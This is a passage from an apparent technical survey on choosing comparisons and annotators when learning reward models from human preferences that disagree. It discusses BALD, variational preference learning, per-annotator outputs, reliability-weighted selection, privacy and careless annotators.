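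When the system knows neither the annotator's camp nor what each camp prefers, the answer alone reveals neither. If the system later learns the annotator's camp, the answer then shows what that camp prefers. Asking someone whose camp is already known gives that information immediately, so choosing the right annotator can matter as much as choosing the right pair.

Even with a correct model, BALD still selects contested pairs, because their score returns to 0.53 bits with every new annotator. After one answer, the system is 90% sure of the person's camp, and a second contested pair scores 0.21 bits. If each person answers nine comparisons and two or three are used to identify their camp, that takes up to a third of the budget. The system interprets these answers correctly, so it isn't mistaking disagreement for reducible uncertainty. But these comparisons are still wasteful if the developer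 only wants to learn the shared parameters and will never serve those annotators individually.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues call the choice of target the central statistical challenge. A developer might want average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personal utility function or an aggregate that is robust to disagreement. The shared part is the better guide for choosing queries when the target is an average or subgroup utility, but the personal part is better for a personal assistant whose shared parameters are already well known. The nuisance-parameter formula can be used in both cases because, as Houlsby and colleagues note, the roles can be swapped so that the function itself is the nuisance.

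### Learning one person's preferences from a few answers

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of annotator disagreement that comes from personal preferences. An encoder network takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, which summarises that person's preferences. The reward model takes an option and z as input, so the same option can have different scores for different people.

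The system trains both networks together by maximising

E[log P(answer | pair, z)] − KL(q(z | the person's other answers) ‖ prior)

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the person's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from the prior, which limits how much the encoder can infer from a few answers. The method needs several labels from each person but no demographic information.

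Poddar and colleagues tested its accuracy with small language models and simulated users. In the Pets data, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the order of the middle two. In data adapted from UltraFeedback, a collection of scored chatbot answers, each user judges by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Method | Pets, disputed pairs only | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users |
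|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry function | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The comparison puts the other two methods at a disadvantage because the researchers removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed or were indecisive. When two equally common users always disagree, a method that ignores who is answering can be right at most half the time, however well it has learned the population's preferences. The result shows that a few answers can identify a simulated user, but not how much this would improve predictions on an ordinary mix of pairs. On the Pets data with all pairs included, the gain was about 5 points.

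At test time, the method actively queries a new user, looking for the set of comparisons whose answers carry the most information about z. Poddar and colleagues point out that comparisons on which annotators' preferences vary are especially informative. Querying contested pairs is the right strategy here because the reward model already represents the disagreement, and each answer shows which side the user is on.

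In simulated control tasks, active querying reached the same performance with half as many queries. The calculation assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, which suits pairs that divide people evenly but not pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. It also treats the trained reward model as fixed. The method keeps a distribution over z but not over the shared parameters, so it would need an ensemble or something similar to choose queries for learning those parameters.

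### A separate output for each annotator

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. They tested this on recorded labels of whether posts were hate speech, which are yes-or-no classifications rather than comparisons. One dataset has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, all labelled by the same six people. The other has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 people.

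With this model, each query can specify both a post and an annotator. Wang and Plank compared five ways of selecting queries:

- random selection
- individual entropy, which picks the annotator and post with the least certain predicted answer
- group entropy, which combines the outputs for all annotators and picks the post with the least certain combined prediction
- vote variance, which picks the post on which the predicted labels are most evenly divided
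- the sum of individual and group entropy

Group entropy and vote variance favour posts that are known to divide people, while individual entropy avoids them. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance that each of three annotators will call a post hateful, and a 5% chance for each of three others. Individual entropy is only 0.29 bits, because the model is confident about each person's label. The average prediction is 50%, so group entropy is 1 bit.

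Group entropy did well on both datasets, while individual entropy did well only on the Gab posts. Random selection was slightly better than group entropy for estimating how much annotators disagreed about a tweet in the Brexit data. On the Gab posts, the rules did about equally well at predicting the majority label.

This may be partly because the experiments limited how many labels could be wasted on one post. Each annotator could label a post only once, so even a rule that favoured a divisive tweet could collect at most six labels for it. Those labels also trained separate outputs for the individual annotators, so the model learned how the annotators differ.

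The choice of model had a clearer effect than the choice of selection rule. With random selection, the model with separate outputs predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-output models, including one that used BALD, and it estimated disagreement much better. This supports correcting the preference model before refining the selection rule, although the two kinds of model used different measures of uncertainty.

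Wang and Plank report savings of up to 70% of the labels. With about 30% of the labels, vote variance reached an F1 score of 52.3 for predicting the majority label, compared with 55.8 for the full dataset. F1 combines missed posts and false alarms in one score, with a maximum of 100. The saving is measured against labelling everything rather than against random selection, which may also come close to the full-dataset score with far fewer labels.

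### Which items need several labels

A system meant to learn how people disagree must decide when one label per item is enough. In early tests, Wang and Plank generally got better results from asking every available annotator about each selected post than from covering more posts with one annotator per post.

Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, instead select items individually. According to Gruber and colleagues, the method first trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item, measured as entropy. It then selects for annotation the items whose predicted entropy differs most from the entropy of the main model's prediction. Wang and Plank note that, with a single-output model, the method improved on labelling without active selection.

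The table applies the rule to four pairs, assuming perfect predictions of annotators' entropy. Regret is the main model's reducible log loss, as defined earlier.

| People who choose option A | Main model's prediction | Difference in entropy (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 2.54 |

The rule correctly skips a contested pair once the model predicts how annotators split. It also selects contested pairs on which the model is too confident, which is useful because reward models often predict a clear winner on pairs that divide people. Predictive entropy would miss these pairs, and so would BALD if every plausible model made the same confident error.

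The last row shows a serious weakness. Entropy measures how evenly people split but not which option they prefer, so a model that reverses the two options' shares gets a score of zero. Comparing predicted probabilities instead of entropies could catch these errors, but this would require a reliable prediction of those shares, which is what the main model is being trained to predict.

### Choosing whom to ask

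Other methods for choosing annotators mostly assume differences in skill. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that their annotators share one utility function, and they leave disagreements about values to social choice theory. They also cite three well-known projects that assumed a single source of feedback despite finding that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), an annotator's reliability can vary between questions, but the system still tries to learn one true reward function. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparison and the annotator together and let each annotator's reliability depend on the topic.

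| Method | What the system chooses | How annotators can differ |
|---|---|---|
| *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* | The annotator, with random comparisons | Known reliability |
| Freedman and colleagues | Whether to ask, and whom | Reliability and cost |
| *The Expertise Problem* | The comparison and the annotator | Reliability that varies by question |
| Liu and colleagues | The comparison and the annotator | Reliability that varies by topic |
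| Wang and Plank | The post and the annotator | Any consistent pattern of labels |

Liu and colleagues multiply the score gap g by a reliability β, which is zero or higher. One answer then contributes

β² × p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

to the system's information, where p is the logistic function of βg and d is the difference between the options' features. The system picks the comparison and annotator that most increase the determinant of the total, the D-optimality criterion described earlier.

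A less reliable annotator is sometimes the better choice. When the gap between two options is zero, doubling an annotator's reliability, β, from 1 to 2 quadruples the information in their answer. When the gap is 2.2, an annotator with β = 1 contributes 0.09, and one with β = 2 contributes only 0.05. The more reliable annotator will almost certainly pick the better option, so their answer reveals little about the size of the gap, while the other annotator's occasional mistakes reveal more. But if the annotator chose the other option because they prefer it, and not by mistake, the system will misread a difference in taste as evidence of a small gap.

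In simulations with 20 annotators and a budget of 1,000 labels, the average error in the learned weights was 3.30 with random selection. Choosing only the annotators reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the comparisons to 1.48, and choosing both to 1.25. The choice of comparison mattered more than the choice of annotator. All four errors exceed the 1.12 that would have resulted from setting every weight to zero, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well they work. The method also stayed stable when the researchers gave it inflated reliability figures, but every simulated annotator shared one utility function.

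A shared utility function can lead this method to exclude people who want something different. Suppose most annotators prefer brief answers, with a fitted gap of 2.2, but a minority chooses the long answer 90% of the time. No positive reliability can reproduce the minority's choices, so their best-fitting reliability is zero, the same as for people who click at random. The factor β² then reduces the value of their answers to zero. The system stops asking them about length, so it avoids wasting queries on contested pairs only by ignoring the minority's preference.

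This matters in practice because Liu and colleagues also applied their method to PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, with annotators sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. They report that it improved reward estimates. In their later survey, however, they describe variation between PRISM's users as a scientific signal rather than a nuisance.

Choosing annotators for their views requires a different criterion. Gruber and colleagues describe a strategy of balancing the annotators selected so that their labels better reflect the range of interpretations in the population. The chain rule suggests another strategy, in which a system could learn what a camp prefers by asking people already known to belong to it. The system would use contested pairs to find out which camp a new person belongs to only when it will need to know that person's preferences later.

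### What it costs to keep track of people

Learning about individuals takes labels. With eight equal-sized camps, identifying a person's camp takes 3 bits of information. An answer that matches the person's preference 90% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits, so the system needs at least six answers per person on average, even with ideal questions. Wang and Plank add that annotators must stay available long enough to provide the labels required for their outputs, and that a model of one pool of annotators may not describe another.

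With a fixed budget, collecting more answers per person also means asking fewer people. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 labels and wants to estimate the share of the population in each of two camps, which are in fact equal in size. Asking 500 people two questions each gives a standard error of at least 2.2 percentage points. Asking 50 people 20 questions each identifies their camps much more reliably, but the standard error rises to 7.1 points because the sample is smaller.

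A separate model for each annotator would have very little data to learn from. Even a small language model may represent an answer with 768 features, so a linear scoring layer would need 768 weights per person. Nine comparisons from that person provide at most nine bits of information about those weights. The system therefore has to pool information across annotators. Variational preference learning does this by summarising each person in a short vector. Liu and colleagues describe a model that instead links recorded information about annotators to features of the options through a few shared patterns of taste.

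Both approaches raise privacy concerns. They need only a consistent code, not a name, to link each annotator's answers, but the answers themselves can reveal personal information. In the college admissions example, a student who wants to read about Pell Grants is probably from a low-income family. A vector that predicts someone's preferences well may also predict things they didn't choose to disclose, so deleting names isn't enough protection.

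Models that allow for individual viewpoints can also fit careless answers as if they reflected a viewpoint. The risk depends on whether the careless answers follow a pattern. Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the answers their encoder received at test time. Their method still beat the alternatives when 25% of the answers were flipped. At 50%, which makes the answers random, it did about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Random answers therefore seem to prevent the method from inferring a personal profile, rather than cause it to infer a false one.

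Annotators who click at random are a bigger problem for a rule based on individual entropy. A model with a separate output for such an annotator will learn to predict 50% on every item. The rule will then keep choosing that annotator, because their answers are the least predictable. This repeats the original mistake, with an unpredictable person in place of a contested pair. Using BALD for each person would avoid it, since the score falls once the model has learned that the annotator's answers are random.

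Careless answers that follow a pattern are harder to detect. Someone who always picks the longer answer to finish quickly looks the same as someone who likes long answers. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle by inferring from disagreement that a task is subjective, then using that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine. They mention a study that asked annotators to explain their labels and had the explanations checked in a second round. Developers can also repeat a comparison with the two options swapped to expose people who always click on the left, though both checks require extra annotation work.
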